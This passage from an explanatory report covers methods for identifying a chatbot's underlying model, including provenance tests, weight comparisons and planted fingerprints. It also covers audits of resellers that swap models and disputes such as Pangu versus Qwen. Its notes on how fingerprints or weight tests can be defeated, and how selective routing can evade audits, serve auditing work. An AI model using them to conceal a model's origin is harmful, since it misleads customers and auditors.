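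The number of hidden tokens can sometimes help show whether a model has had further training. In the earlier example, Fern's API reported the same 382 hidden tokens with each message, enough for about 300 English words. If Fern also knew details of thousands of Hollis's seed varieties, and Larch didn't, the details could not all have come from the system prompt. Retrieved documents would normally make the hidden count vary, so a steady count would point towards further training. A large count wouldn't rule out further training, because a fine-tune can have a long system prompt too.

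### Matching hidden instructions

White and colleagues tested whether two conversations come from the same agent, but did not try to recover the wording of a system prompt. Their test uses a cross-encoder, a neural network that takes both transcripts as input and scores how likely they are to match. They trained it on conversations under 15 system prompts and tested it on conversations under five others. Both conversations in a pair covered the same topic and used the same base model, so only the prompt could differ.

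The network still missed many matches, despite an AUC of 0.768 for one pair and 0.943 for 50 conversations per agent. With one pair, it found only 37% of the true matches while wrongly matching 9.5% of different agents. With 50 conversations per agent, it found 76% while wrongly matching 7.3%. It did almost as well on three base models that were not in its training data, with an AUC of 0.75 for one pair. Having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the AUC by 0.10.

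There were only five test prompts, and GPT-5.2 wrote all of them. A real operator's revisions may also be subtler than the difference between two unrelated prompts. In a separate experiment with known prompts, a classifier could tell a prompt from its summary nearly 99% of the time, but from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time.

White and colleagues also tried the cross-encoder on the five airline assistants. After they removed airline names, disguised flight details and dropped the first turn, the AUC was 0.867, and 0.927 when they combined 50 comparisons. The airlines may use different base models and tools as well as different prompts, so these results are evidence that the method can recognise a product, but not that it isolates the prompt.

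An investigator could use such a test to check whether Fern changed between May and June, or whether a rival's gardening chatbot has the same set-up. If the conversations don't match, the prompt or the model may be different. The experiments included no fine-tunes of the six base models, so they don't show how often fine-tuning would look like a new prompt.

### Testing descent from text

A provenance test asks whether one model derives from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed one that needs only text. The tester gives both models the same unfinished pieces of text, chosen so that the next token is hard to predict, and counts how often they continue with the same token. For T prompts, the similarity is

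μ = (1/T) × (number of prompts on which both models give the same next token).

No fixed value of μ indicates descent, because unrelated models agree fairly often. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which have similar abilities but are not its ancestors. The tester then uses a z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions, to check whether μ is higher for the suspected parent than for each control.

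Suppose Fern's model agrees with Larch on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. The difference is 5.6 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in ten million trials. With ten controls, the tester needs all ten comparisons to be significant. The tester uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%, so the smallest p value must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

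Nikolić and colleagues tested two collections with more than 600 models in total. Using 3,000 prompts, they found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs they reported were correct. With more prompts, they found more true pairs but also reported more false ones, which is unusual for a statistical test. This happened because a large sample can reveal a small similarity between unrelated models, such as two medical models trained on much the same texts.

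The choice of controls mattered even more. With four random controls, precision (the share of reported pairs that were correct) fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included many specialised models. An investigator who tested Fern against Larch using only coding models as controls might mistake their shared knowledge of gardening for evidence that one was derived from the other.

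All the models in these experiments had four billion parameters or fewer, and the tester could give them raw text to continue. A chatbot usually puts the text inside a conversation and replies to it instead of continuing it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested how much this matters on 56 public models. Nikolić and colleagues' test had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received raw text, but this fell to 0.556, little better than guessing, when each model received messages in its recommended format.

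Stemma, the researchers' own method, uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the suspected parent model reliably picks the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model usually doesn't. The tester asks the model being tested each question with the options in four different orders and counts how often it repeats the parent's mistake. In one example, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave its parent's wrong answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3 1.7B did so on 10.

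Across 770 pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. It did slightly better on a set of pairs that included system prompts, role-play, retrieval and changed settings, with an AUC of 0.995 and a detection rate of 93.5%. These are the best results so far for text-only tests under realistic conditions, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters and the tests didn't include attempts to evade detection.

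If an investigator compared Fern with 60 possible parents, only one of them correct, a 1% false positive rate would give about a 45% chance of at least one false match, assuming independent errors. Fern's instructions could also cause a false negative. Stemma counts a refusal as a failure to match, so a chatbot that answers only gardening questions might look unrelated to its own base model. Building the test also requires the parent's log-probabilities, which rules out many closed models.

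### Signatures in log-probabilities

If the chatbot's own API returns log-probabilities, an investigator may be able to tell an unchanged model from a fine-tune whatever its system prompt. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a method based on the last steps of the calculation. A modern model rescales its internal numbers to a standard size, then converts them into one score per token:

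scores = W(γu + β).

Here u is the rescaled list of numbers, γ and β stretch and shift it, and W converts it into scores. Because u always has the same length, its possible values lie on a sphere. The other terms turn that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, and every output of the model falls on it. The prompt affects only where on the ellipse an output falls. In a test with Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, an output's distance from each model's ellipse clearly identified the model that produced it.

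If Fern's outputs did not lie on Larch's ellipse, Hollis would not be running plain Larch with a prompt. A match would be less conclusive, because the ellipse depends only on W, γ and β. Many fine-tuning methods that take little compute don't change them, so the resulting models would keep Larch's ellipse.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a more fragile signature, based on the order in which a model ranks tokens. According to the paper, any change to the weights changes this signature completely. If that includes changes outside the last layer, a match would rule out even a light fine-tune. The signature is useless for tracing model families, because every descendant of Larch would have a new one.

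Both signatures are hard to copy. The best known method for copying the ellipse needs a number of queries that grows with the cube of u's length, or about 69 billion for a model with 4,096 internal numbers. Someone might still be able to fake individual outputs without reconstructing the whole ellipse, and *Token Rankings* describes that as an open question for both signatures. Access is the more immediate problem, since many services withhold some or all log-probabilities.

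### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has both models' weights can test for descent directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models began training from separate random weights. The order of the thousands of units in each layer is arbitrary, so two laboratories that train the same design separately will get unrelated orders, while a fine-tune keeps its base model's order.

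The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, the models are almost certainly related. Unrelated models with only five units would line up perfectly by chance once in 120 times, and with thousands of units the probability is practically zero.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share Llama 2's design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

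Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. A second version of the test realigns the units first and also works on models with different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used by Meta to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, though it does not give exact p-values.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the shuffling problem by multiplying the matrices that lead into and out of each block of the network. Reordering the units between them has no effect on the product, M. Separately trained models still have a similar pattern along M's diagonal, so the method subtracts it:

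R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' versions of R, which is near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for strangers.

The score perfectly separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from other models on 45 pairs of small language models. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of Llama 2 and seven unrelated ones. The small models had only about 30 million parameters, and just three of the 45 pairs involved distillation, so the result needs a larger test. The score also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes a test that works across different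 tokenizers and layer counts.

Thakur and Khoury's score for two models is the same in either order, so it can't show which one is the parent. Two fine-tunes of the same base model would also look related, even though neither came from the other. Release dates, dated files and training records are better evidence of which model was derived from the other.

### Copied answers and inherited weights

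A new model distilled from Larch's replies would learn some of Larch's phrases and mistakes without sharing any of its weights. Two laboratories can also produce similar models by accident if they train on much the same web pages.

| Relationship to Larch | Similar answers? | Related weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of Larch | Usually | Yes |
| New model trained on Larch's answers | Often | No |
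| New model trained on much the same data | Sometimes | No |
| Sister model from the same base | Usually | Yes |

Stemma's benchmark counts fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions all as related, so an investigator can't tell from a high score which kind they have found. The weight tests of Zhu and colleagues and of Thakur and Khoury treat a distilled model that started from fresh weights as independent. An investigator with only Fern's answers should therefore write that its model "resembles Larch", and use "derived from Larch" only with evidence from the weights or the developer.

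A developer with its own training records has another way to deal with shared data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. If Northlight shuffled its data before training Larch, a rival training on the same data would almost certainly have used a different order. A suspect model that has memorized Northlight's later examples best therefore probably descends from Larch or its outputs. The test requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models, and developers may not want outsiders to see their data.

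### Fingerprints planted by the developer

Before releasing a model, a developer can prepare for such disputes by training it to give unusual answers to secret questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary questions with sensible but unlikely answers. For example, a model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for Germany's official language. Such questions are hard for an operator to filter out, and teaching the model these answers distorts it less than teaching it to answer with random words.

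They planted 24,576 of these fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, with little loss of ability. More of them survived further training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, than with two earlier designs. Having many fingerprints helps because each test may reveal a question to the operator, who can then block it. A developer can also put different fingerprints in each customer's copy, so Northlight could tell whether Fern came from the copy it gave to Tessel.

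Not all the fingerprints need to survive. If the developer chose each answer at random from k unlikely tokens and tests M questions, the chance that an unrelated model matches more than m of them is at most

exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²].

With k = 3, as in the experiments, and 100 questions, the probability of getting more than 60 matches by chance is less than one in a million. Further training could erase more than a third of the fingerprints and still leave strong evidence. This calculation holds only if the developer chose the answers in advance. Otherwise, the developer could search for oddities in a rival's model and call them fingerprints. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the list of questions and answers before release would help rule this out.

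Fingerprints in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) survived even better. They store a coded string of bits in a pattern of answers, and nearly every bit remained after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions. At least 96% of the bits also survived when the researchers stored the weights at 4-bit precision. But these changes were fairly light compared with the continued pretraining that Cursor gave Composer 2.

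Pruning, which removes parts of a network, can do more damage. The fingerprint proposed in *EverTracer* (2025) worked 72% of the time after one kind of pruning and less than 30% of the time after three others. Merging a model's weights with another's can erase a fingerprint. A missing fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't derived from the fingerprinted one, and an outsider can't look for a fingerprint without the developer's help.

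### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had trained itself. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B by upcycling. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts", where different parts of the network handle different tokens.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) based the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on a comparison of the two models' attention matrices, which control how a model uses earlier words. Each layer has four of these matrices. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each one, which gave one curve per matrix type from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and measured the correlation between the two models' curves. It averaged 0.927, compared with 0.3 to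 0.7 for most pairs among 12 models.

Models known to descend from others gave similar results. The curves for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models were almost identical to those of its Llama base, and a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from an earlier Qwen kept its parent's pattern. Pangu's feed-forward matrices, another part of each layer, also resembled Qwen's. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that HonestAGI had also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's code.

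Huawei denied the accusation the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), its laboratory said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged referring to other open-source code. This could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model without using the model's weights.

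The correlation is harder to dismiss, but it isn't proof. The method reduces each matrix's millions of numbers to one, and two smooth curves that rise and fall at similar depths will correlate strongly. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the curves partly reflect a model's design. They also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attribute to shared training methods, so similar training might produce a high correlation even when neither model was derived from the other. They cite Pangu's reported 13 trillion training tokens to show that their fingerprint survives heavy training, but this assumes that Pangu came from Qwen.

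HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The deletion isn't evidence for or against its findings. The resemblance is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that one model was derived from the other. Because both companies published their weights, anyone could run a stronger test that matches individual units. Huawei could also support its case by showing saved versions of the model from early in training.

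In January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of an AI start-up, claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese developer Zhipu. Ko had found a similarity of 96.8% in parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters, which adjust the scale of internal numbers, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its training records. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within a week with a public apology and technical verification.

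A figure like 96.8% can be almost meaningless for such parameters. Two unrelated lists of numbers that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.18, have a cosine similarity of about 97% because all the numbers are close to 1. Subtracting the average before comparing the lists removes this effect. *solar vs glm*, a later analysis from Ko's company, concluded that LayerNorm alone is "insufficient to decide derivation". Shared code had added to the suspicion, as in Huawei's case. Digital Today reports that Upstage had used open-source code to help others run its model, and then corrected the licence notice.

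### What outsiders can learn about a private fine-tune

Tessel never published its version of Larch, so an outside investigator can't compare its weights with anything. Testing Fern's answers may still place it in Larch's family, unless Tessel trained the model very heavily or Hollis's instructions block the questions. If an equality test also shows that Fern differs from plain Larch under every plausible prompt, a fine-tune becomes more likely. The amount of further training, which can matter under the EU's AI Act, is hard to estimate from Fern's answers.

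Tessel's training data and purpose are even harder to recover, because very different training can produce the same behaviour. Fern might recommend Hollis's seeds because Tessel trained it on sales conversations, because of an instruction in the system prompt, or because the harness supplies a catalogue. Even if Fern answered gardening questions very well, that wouldn't show that Tessel used answers from professional gardeners, since it might have used textbooks or another model's replies.

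Models occasionally repeat long passages from their training data. If Fern reproduced several paragraphs from a little-known gardening manual, the investigator should first check whether Larch does the same and whether Fern could have retrieved the text from the web. If neither explains it, the manual was probably in Tessel's data, though the passage would not show what else was there or why Tessel chose it.

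## How often services run a different model from the one they name

The main field audits cover companies that resell API access to other companies' models. Resellers are easier to test than consumer apps because they name an exact model and usually let the customer control the prompt. Nearly half of the endpoints failed in one audit and a quarter in another, but neither figure is a rate of fraud or applies to apps such as ChatGPT.

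### Resellers that researchers use

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer leading models in countries where the developers don't sell them. They checked the published code of papers at two 2024 conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API used at least one shadow API. They then searched other code for the web addresses of those APIs and found 17 resellers and 187 papers that relied on them. Fifteen of the 17 gave no company name or registration that the researchers could verify, and all of them often changed suppliers without telling customers the details.

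The researchers chose three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to eight unusual questions, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one named. It identified all eight models correctly through their official APIs.

Some of the 11 failures are more suspicious than others. Four endpoints matched another developer's model. For example, the endpoint that reseller H labelled GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The other seven matched a relative of the named model, and in four of those cases the relative was more expensive. Reseller E charged $0.07 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google sold for $0.30. A reseller paying Google's price would lose money on that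 swap, so LLMmap may have confused the two models.

Customers who requested GPT-5 from resellers A and E probably didn't get it in its normal form, but the audit doesn't establish what they got instead. Model Equality Testing, which compares two sets of answers, found that both resellers' answers differed from those of the official GPT-5. LLMmap matched both to GLM-4-9B, but it can only return models on its list, and neither match was close. Both resellers also scored only moderately below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably fail most of those problems, so it is probably not what the resellers were running.

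A customer may get the right model and still get much worse answers. The largest drop in quality came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed the LLMmap fingerprint test on all three resellers. It got 83.82% of the questions right on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, through Google's API, but only about 37% through each reseller. Its score on a legal benchmark fell by 40 to 43 points. The similar scores across resellers suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier, a changed setting or answers that were cut short, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed the fingerprint test on reseller A, but its AIME score there was 40 points lower than through the official API.

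LLMmap's error rate is uncertain. It was 96% accurate when the researchers tested it on endpoints whose true models they knew. But when Fang and colleagues tried it on 16 genuine models, it wrongly flagged five. At that rate, it would wrongly flag seven or eight of 24 genuine endpoints.

### Gateways and relay platforms

A gateway gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. The tool sends the model 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, five times each, and requires it to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. A classifier then predicts whether each of the 275 replies came from the named model, using features such as the number of steps and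 whether the answer is right.

| Named model | Replies recognised, official API | Replies recognised, lowest and highest gateway | Gateways tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 47% and 95% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 13% and 97% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 55% and 96% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 58% and 97% | 6 |

The gateway that scored 13% was almost certainly not serving ordinary GPT-5 most of the time. If the classifier never mistook the substitute's replies for GPT-5's, about 87% of the replies came from something else. A score of 70% is harder to interpret, because the gateway might send nearly a third of its requests to another model, or it might run the right model for every request but change the prompt or shorten the replies. Lin and colleagues don't estimate a substitution rate from these scores.

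They also found problems that a test of the model's identity would miss. One gateway's replies matched the named GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini models at least 90% of the time, but it charged $11.09 for GPT-4o usage that should have cost $6.81 at its own published prices. On another gateway, GPT-4o was asked at turn 24 of a 25-turn conversation about details from earlier turns. It gave correct details in only one of five runs, while the official version did so in all five. That gateway might have switched to a weaker model or deleted old messages to save tokens.

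Fang and colleagues ran KBF, their test based on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, on eleven platforms that relay requests to other companies' models. They give detailed results for 28 endpoints on six of them. KBF flagged seven endpoints, or 25%. Two of the seven were close to the cut-off, leaving five clear failures, or 18% of the 28.

The size of the disagreement helps separate these cases. On one platform, the endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the recorded answers 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the genuine model. Different models disagreed about that often in the team's earlier experiments, so full substitution is plausible. On another platform the rate was 19.7%, perhaps because the platform sent only some requests to another model or altered the set-up. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate and don't claim to know the cause.

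Price was a useful warning sign in this audit. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged the cheaper version on two and the more expensive version on one. But price did not help predict the loss of accuracy on the three shadow APIs, and reseller A charged OpenAI's full price for its dubious GPT-5.

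### Why the rates differ

The failure rate an audit finds depends heavily on which models it tests. In the KBF audit, six of the 11 Claude endpoints failed (55%), but only one of the 17 others did (6%). Claude Opus and Sonnet were the most expensive models in the audit, so a reseller had the most to gain by replacing them. The shadow API study included no Claude models.

The audits also define a mismatch differently. An endpoint fails LLMmap if another model is a closer match than the named one, while KBF allows for the genuine model's inconsistency. KBF avoided LLMmap's false alarms, and GateScope raised no false alarms on 12 genuine models.

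Chance could account for much of the remaining gap. If the true failure rates were the same, a difference as large as that between 11 failures in 24 endpoints and seven in 28 would occur more than one time in ten. Endpoints on the same platform also aren't independent, since one dishonest operator can produce several failures. All three teams withhold the services' names, so readers can't tell whether the samples overlap or include the same service more than once.

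These figures are a poor guide to well-known consumer apps. The shadow APIs sell other companies' models, often to people who can't buy them directly, and most of their operators would be hard to trace or sue. OpenAI, by contrast, has its own models to run in ChatGPT and would risk its reputation by misleading users about them. It could still save money by using a smaller GPT model than users expect, so the rate for such apps is unknown rather than zero. The figures are more relevant to a company like Hollis, which buys its model from a host and could be deceived.

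### Kimi answers that came from Claude

The most serious allegation about a well-known chatbot brand concerns Kimi, the name Moonshot AI uses for both its chatbot and its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Claude's Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

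Anthropic could see this traffic because the requests arrived at its own service. It describes one user who thought they were using Kimi and asked it to analyse surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, and an engineer whose request contained working passwords or keys from several Chinese companies. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot.

The requests alone would not prove that customers received Claude's answers. Anthropic also caught Xiaomi sending its users' conversations to Claude, but concluded that Xiaomi was replaying saved conversations to produce training data, and found no sign that it had shown users the answers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it ruled out the same practice at Moonshot. The timing of the requests might show whether the conversations were live, since a live customer would have to wait for Claude's reply.

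Anthropic also doesn't say what share of Kimi's requests went to Claude, or whether those requests came from the consumer app, the API or both. The 300,000 requests are easy to confuse with a much larger figure in the same report. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) describes more than 23 million user inputs from Moonshot. Anthropic gives that number for all the exchanges in Moonshot's distillation campaign between May and July, not all of which necessarily began with a customer's question.

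Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites unnamed people who said that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Dellinger adds that the regulator had questioned executives from several laboratories before narrowing its inquiry to these two. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that Alibaba, which Anthropic accused of a larger distillation campaign, was not the focus. Dellinger and Stan both rely on The Information's report, so the three articles count as one source. The reported inquiry doesn't establish that any data leaked.

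Anthropic similarly alleges that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text showing that the customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, then forwarded requests from selected customers to Claude Opus. If so, an auditor who tested DeepSeek with plain API calls would have found nothing wrong. To detect the switch, the auditor would have to use the same tools, and perhaps an account that DeepSeek had selected.

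### Routing inside ChatGPT

Companies also switch between their own models, sometimes openly. In September 2025, OpenAI tested switching ChatGPT to a different model for sensitive conversations. An investigator who asked only about non-sensitive topics, such as growing tomatoes, would not have triggered the switch. LLMmap's requests for harmful instructions might have triggered it, and LLMmap would then have identified the model that handles sensitive messages instead of the one that answers everything else.

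Usage limits, such as the weekly allowance on ChatGPT's $200 plan, can also interfere with a test, because an investigator who sends hundreds of messages could cause the model switch that the test then detects. It helps to record the time, plan and displayed model name for every message, and to score early and late answers separately.

OpenAI announced the first of these switches and explains the second on a help page, though a user could easily have missed both notices. The allegation against Moonshot is different because the requests supposedly went to another company under a false name, and Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

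### Fraud and more ordinary explanations

If Fern matches Larch in 70 of 100 test conversations and a smaller model in the other 30, the pattern of those 30 can suggest why. If they all fall within a two-hour period, Cumulo may have had an outage and used a backup. If they all concern poisonous plants, Hollis may be sending risky questions to a model that handles them more cautiously. If they come only from free accounts or busy evenings, saving money is a likely motive. If every conversation after a certain date matches the smaller model, an update is more likely.

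These explanations can overlap. Eleven of the 17 shadow APIs run on open-source software that can route requests and retry failed ones automatically, so a service could start using a substitute model as a backup and keep using it because it is cheaper.

Using a cheaper model to save money is not fraud in itself. Hollis might have agreed that Cumulo could use a smaller model for easy questions, and Fern's terms might include a notice that several models answer customers' questions. It would be much closer to fraud if Cumulo promised that Tessel's fine-tune would answer every question, charged for it, and knowingly used something cheaper. The answers can reveal the swap, but evidence of the promise and of Cumulo's knowledge has to come from contracts, invoices, messages or server logs.

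If only recognisable test questions reached the genuine model, that would be hard to explain innocently. An investigator could check for this by sending two requests for the same information at the same time from the same account, one worded as a test question and the other as an everyday request.

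## What the law makes developers and operators disclose

The law makes companies publish very little of what their contracts and server logs contain. China requires most public chatbots to display a model's name. Rules in the European Union and the United States mostly require operators to tell people they are talking to software, or require developers to describe their models to regulators and business customers.

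| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | Does the public learn the base model's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing and display rules | Operator | Regulator and public | Often, but a fine-tune can appear under its own name |
| EU notice about AI | Operator | Users | No |
| EU model documentation | Developer | Companies that build on the model; regulators on request | No |
| EU training summary | Developer, and some companies that modify a model | Public | Yes, if the company that modified the model has to publish one |
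| US companion chatbot laws | Operator | Users | No |
| California's training-data law | Developer, including companies that fine-tune | Public | Not necessarily |
| H.R. 8094, a US bill | Companies offering very large, widely used or high-risk models | Regulator and public | Sometimes, through a link |

### China's lists of models and apps

China's main rules for chatbots are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

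In China, an operator goes through one of two procedures if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators seem to interpret this condition broadly. The registered apps that *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) highlights include a dictionary and the customer-service assistant of Didi, a ride-hailing company. Registration is the lighter, local procedure, for apps that directly call a model someone has already filed. Filing ends with the national regulator and covers services that run their own model.

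The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, requires an app that is already live to show which filed or registered service it uses, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. The app must give the model's name and its filing or launch number. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) had already reported the rule in almost the same words.

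China's official lists are growing fast. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps. Local offices registered 224 apps in September and October, compared with 133 in the two months before, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registered apps are more relevant to this kind of investigation because many are branded products that run on another company's model.

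### Reading a Chinese filing number

The type of number suggests what the operator did to the model. According to Sabio, an operator generally needs a full filing if it fine-tunes, merges or distils models, or runs an open-weight model itself. It doesn't normally need one if it only writes prompts or designs an interface for an unchanged model. A launch number suggests that the app calls a filed model without changing it. A filing number suggests that the operator built or modified the model, or runs a copy on its own machines. This is the usual practice, but local offices can differ, and Sabio works for a consultancy that sells help with these procedures.

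In mainland China, the public may learn less about a chatbot's base model from a full filing than from registration, although a full filing is more demanding. Suppose that Hollis offered Fern there and that Northlight had filed Larch. If Fern called Larch unchanged, Hollis could register the app, and the notice in Fern should name Larch as filed. If Fern used Tessel's fine-tune, Hollis would probably need a full filing. The fine-tune could then appear on the national list as "Hollis Gardening Model", and Hollis could display that name and number without mentioning Larch.

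The names on the lists can also mislead. Sabio warns that a filing may use a technical name that differs from the consumer brand, and that one company may have several filings for different models. Some registered apps, including those of Tencent Music and the appliance maker Gree, have "large model" in their Chinese names. Registration is for apps that call a model already on file, so such a name doesn't show that the operator trained anything.

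An investigator should search the official lists for the number shown in the app, because a number is harder to confuse than a name. If the entry doesn't match the company named in the app's terms of service, the app may be showing its supplier's number, which would identify the supplier, or a number it has no right to use.

The lists are poor evidence of a model's exact version. The regulator reported only one changed filing in September and October, out of more than 1,100 services already listed. Companies surely updated far more than one model in those two months, so most updates probably don't change the entry.

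Regulators receive more information than the public does. According to Sabio, a typical registration package contains the underlying model's name, provider and filing number, the contract for using it, a technical description, and descriptions of the prompts and knowledge bases. Sabio also lists omitting secondary models as a common mistake, so even an honest application may describe only part of a product.

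### Enforcement in China

China's internet regulator began a four-month campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that it would include checks on whether large models were properly registered. By early July, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total also covers weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, and the report doesn't give a separate figure for missing filings.

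Huawei began checking AI filings in its app store during the campaign. This may improve compliance more than occasional penalties do, because a store can block an app before anyone installs it. An app's presence in that store is therefore weak evidence that its operator had some filing to show.

In September the regulator published ten enforcement cases, which Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) reproduces. One concerned a Jiangsu company whose two websites resold access to several companies' models. The local office warned it for skipping a required security assessment. It is unclear from the case summary whether the sites delivered the models they named.

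None of the ten cases was about a missing or false model name. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) attributes the display rule to the Interim Measures, but the rule is in the regulator's notices, not the articles of the Measures. A breach of the display rule alone might therefore be harder to punish.

In another case, the authorities took down a chatbot and image generator in Sichuan, partly because its files lacked hidden labels. Chinese rules require these labels, which are stored in the file's metadata and include the service provider's name or a code for it. An investigator with a file exported from a Chinese chatbot should check the metadata before opening the file in other software, which might remove the label. But the label identifies the service, which may run on somebody else's model.

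A displayed name is also only the operator's claim. If Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a notice naming Kimi would have been wrong for those answers. The notice would still have helped an auditor, who could have tested the service against Kimi.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Hollis is probably the provider of Fern as a system, even though it did no training, while Northlight is the provider of Larch as a general-purpose AI model. A garden centre that put Fern on a tablet for its staff would be a deployer, but someone who asks Fern about their own tomatoes is neither a provider nor a deployer.

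Under Article 50, Hollis must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first interaction. "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would be enough, so the notice doesn't help to identify Larch.

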